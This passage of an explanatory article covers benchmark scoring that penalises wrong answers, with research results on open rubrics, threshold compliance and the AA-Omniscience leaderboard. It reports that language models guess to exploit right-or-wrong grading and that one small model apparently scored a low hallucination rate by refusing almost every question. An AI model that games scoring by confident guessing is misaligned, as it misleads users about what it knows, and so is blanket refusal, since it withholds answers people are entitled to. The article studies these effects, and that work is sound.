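On seven sets of questions with Wikipedia retrieval, Sun and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter agent averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. It made about 21% fewer searches on questions that needed one fact and 7% more on questions that needed several, so it learned to search where searching helped. But the method offers no reward for abstaining, and the final answer still counts only as right or wrong. The agent could even be rewarded for retrieving a misleading passage if the passage made it more certain of a false conclusion. A developer would still have to add one of the other rewards, or a cut-off on the estimated reliability, to make the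 agent report that a search had failed.

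## Would tests that penalise wrong answers reduce guessing?

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. One remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p),

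which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L).

This break-even probability is the confidence threshold, t. The table lists t for four penalties, along with the average score for a guess with a 10% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Average score for a 10% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 |

A test can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention, where t is the confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because it is easier to understand. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns three quarters of a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 2025 preprint misprints the equivalent penalty as 2 instead of 3.

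Even a small penalty discourages poor guesses. In the earlier example of a model that takes a 100-question test with search, guesses after a failed search were right 10% of the time, so a penalty of one ninth of a point per wrong answer would cancel their average gain. With a penalty of one point, the model that always answers scores 78 − 22 = 56, while the model that abstains after failed searches scores 76 − 4 = 72, despite having two fewer correct answers.

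Exams for people have long used the same idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and older versions of the SAT have either penalised wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. On a test with five options per question, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold at 20%, so a random guess gains nothing on average. In computing, the idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Such a system does best if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

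### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model how a test scores errors and abstentions. They call a question that includes this information an open rubric. For a 75% threshold, they would tell the model that an abstention counts as 75% correct and that it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%. For a penalty of zero, they would tell it to make its best guess.

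If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, the model has no way to match its caution to the penalty. No single level of caution gives the best score at every penalty, so developers would have reason to argue about which penalty is fair. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The choice of penalty then matters less, and running the test at several penalties shows whether the model adjusts.

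Kalai and colleagues want open rubrics added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because nearly all of these benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues reused their simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. They then ran the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions again with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points stated in the prompt. The table shows the average score per question when the penalty for an error is one point.

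| Model | Penalty hidden, no check | Penalty hidden, with check | Penalty stated, no check | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the models were told the penalty, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, so a developer who chose methods by these scores would adopt it. The check also helped all four models when they were not told about the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to favour it.

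Stating the penalty raised the scores of all four models even without the check. Grok 4's score rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. These results are the most direct evidence that an open rubric can reduce guessing in strong models.

The improvement at a penalty of zero is less relevant because abstention played no part in it. Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers aren't penalised, so the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%.

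Without the check, all four models had become more cautious at penalties of 3 and 9, but not nearly enough to avoid scoring below zero.

Kalai and colleagues mention no search tool, so the experiment probably did not test the remedy on retrieval. The threshold formula still applies after a failed search, because it depends only on the chance that the answer is right. But a model that has just read several pages on the right topic may overestimate that chance, and the experiment could not show whether this happens.

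### Do models follow a stated threshold?

An open rubric works as intended only if the model responds to the penalty it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, so their average scores became strongly negative. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Scores improved when the researchers applied the best decision rule to the models' confidence.

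In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and the versions came from different stages of post-training. One prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and another added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates.

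| Prompt | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line had a large effect, but raising the threshold had almost none, or even made the models answer slightly more often. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might wrongly conclude that the models were carefully following the 75% threshold.

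With the added line, abstention had little room to rise. But four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions with that line increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%. With the original wording, the 12 versions also declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, which no fixed level of confidence can justify.

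The models had trouble acting on their chance of being right as well as estimating it. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

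A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities. The program then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The system answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at a 75% threshold, the system scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

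Training helped only partly. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a 75% threshold, the share it answered jumped from 5% to 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

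These models were small, and the four strong models on SimpleQA adjusted better. Both results suggest that a benchmark should publish scores at several thresholds, because a high abstention rate at one threshold may come from the prompt's wording.

### AA-Omniscience, a public test with a penalty

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, has penalized errors since November 2025. Jackson and colleagues calculate its main score as

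100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know, or that it needs more context or tools, is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

The first version of the test had 6,000 questions in 42 fields, including law, health and software. Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But when they didn't give a correct answer, they gave a wrong one 64% and 81% of the time respectively (the test's "hallucination rate"). GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong and had a net score of roughly −10.

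A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. No model refused more than 58% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

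Most of that improvement comes from knowing more answers. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong, compared with 79% and about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the older model's hallucination rate was lower, at 48% compared with 57%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed.

Google's models changed in the opposite direction. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although the model had the highest net score at the time. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%. One would expect a drop like this if Google had started penalising errors in training, but the leaderboard can't show why it happened.

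A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good at judging what it knows, so readers also need to consider its accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, presumably because it refused to answer almost all of the questions.

### Who reports penalized scores?

Some developers now publish scores that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score of correct answers minus errors. Artificial Analysis also counts hallucinations in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. In version 4, AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate each made up 6.25% of the index. Accuracy now counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

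This way of combining the two measures has an odd effect. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and gives no answer or a partly correct one on the other 9. That earns it

10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) ≈ 10.04 points.

If it had answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, it would have earned

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points.

The extra correct answer lowers the total because it leaves fewer non-correct responses, so the 12 errors make up a larger share of them. The net score doesn't have this problem.

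Penalties are less common in tests of search. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* takes off four points for an error in its retrieval test, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. But BrowseComp still ranks models by correct answers alone. AA-Omniscience is the only test in the Intelligence Index with a separate hallucination score, and it doesn't allow search.

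Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, outside the index. Agents write legal documents from source files, and any document with a material hallucination scores zero, even if the rest is perfect. An agent that does otherwise good work can therefore lose its whole score by inventing a detail. But an agent that can't complete the task presumably also scores zero if it admits this, so it would still lose nothing by inventing an answer.

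A penalty for wrong answers would be fairly easy to add to BrowseComp because models already have to report their confidence in each answer. Scorers could count every answer below a chosen confidence threshold as an abstention and recalculate the scores without running the models again. A model would then benefit from reporting low confidence after a failed search. The new scores would not show whether the model abstains on its own, but a chatbot could use the same threshold to withhold low-confidence answers.

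### Objections to penalties

Users almost never tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with unstated scoring have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use. A developer could put a confidence threshold in the chatbot's hidden instructions, higher for medical questions than for film trivia. But Moon's results suggest that small models may not follow it, so a separate check on each answer may be more reliable.

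The right penalty also depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. A single error penalty treats both alike. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is 55% sure, and that level of confidence is reasonable for trivia but far too low for a drug dose. Testing at several penalties shows how well a model adapts to different stakes, but someone still has to decide which score to use for ranking models on a leaderboard.

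Another problem is that most tests sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained, while a useful response to a failed search may fit none of these. For example, a model might say that it found no source but vaguely remembers a name. In a similar case in the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. It says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response counts as an abstention and scores 0, the same as a bare "I don't know".

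*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that tests should instead measure how a model spreads probability over the possible answers, including abstention. A score based on stated probabilities could give more credit to a model that has narrowed the answer to two names than to one that hasn't narrowed it at all. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Until tests can do so, penalising wrong answers could lead developers to train models to leave out tentative answers that users could have checked.

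Finally, a model may learn to abstain only when the prompt states the scoring. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when the prompt told it to guess, so a few words can change how often a model abstains. Kalai and colleagues see that flexibility as a goal, since people also guess more in exams than in daily life. But it is a problem if the model goes back to guessing when a user asks an ordinary question.

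Testing a model with and without the stated penalty, and scoring both versions the same way, would show how much its answers depend on being told about the penalty. In the SimpleQA experiment, stating a one-point penalty raised Grok 4's score by 0.20 per question but Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.03. Grok 4's score with the penalty stated would therefore be a poor guide to how it answers ordinary questions.
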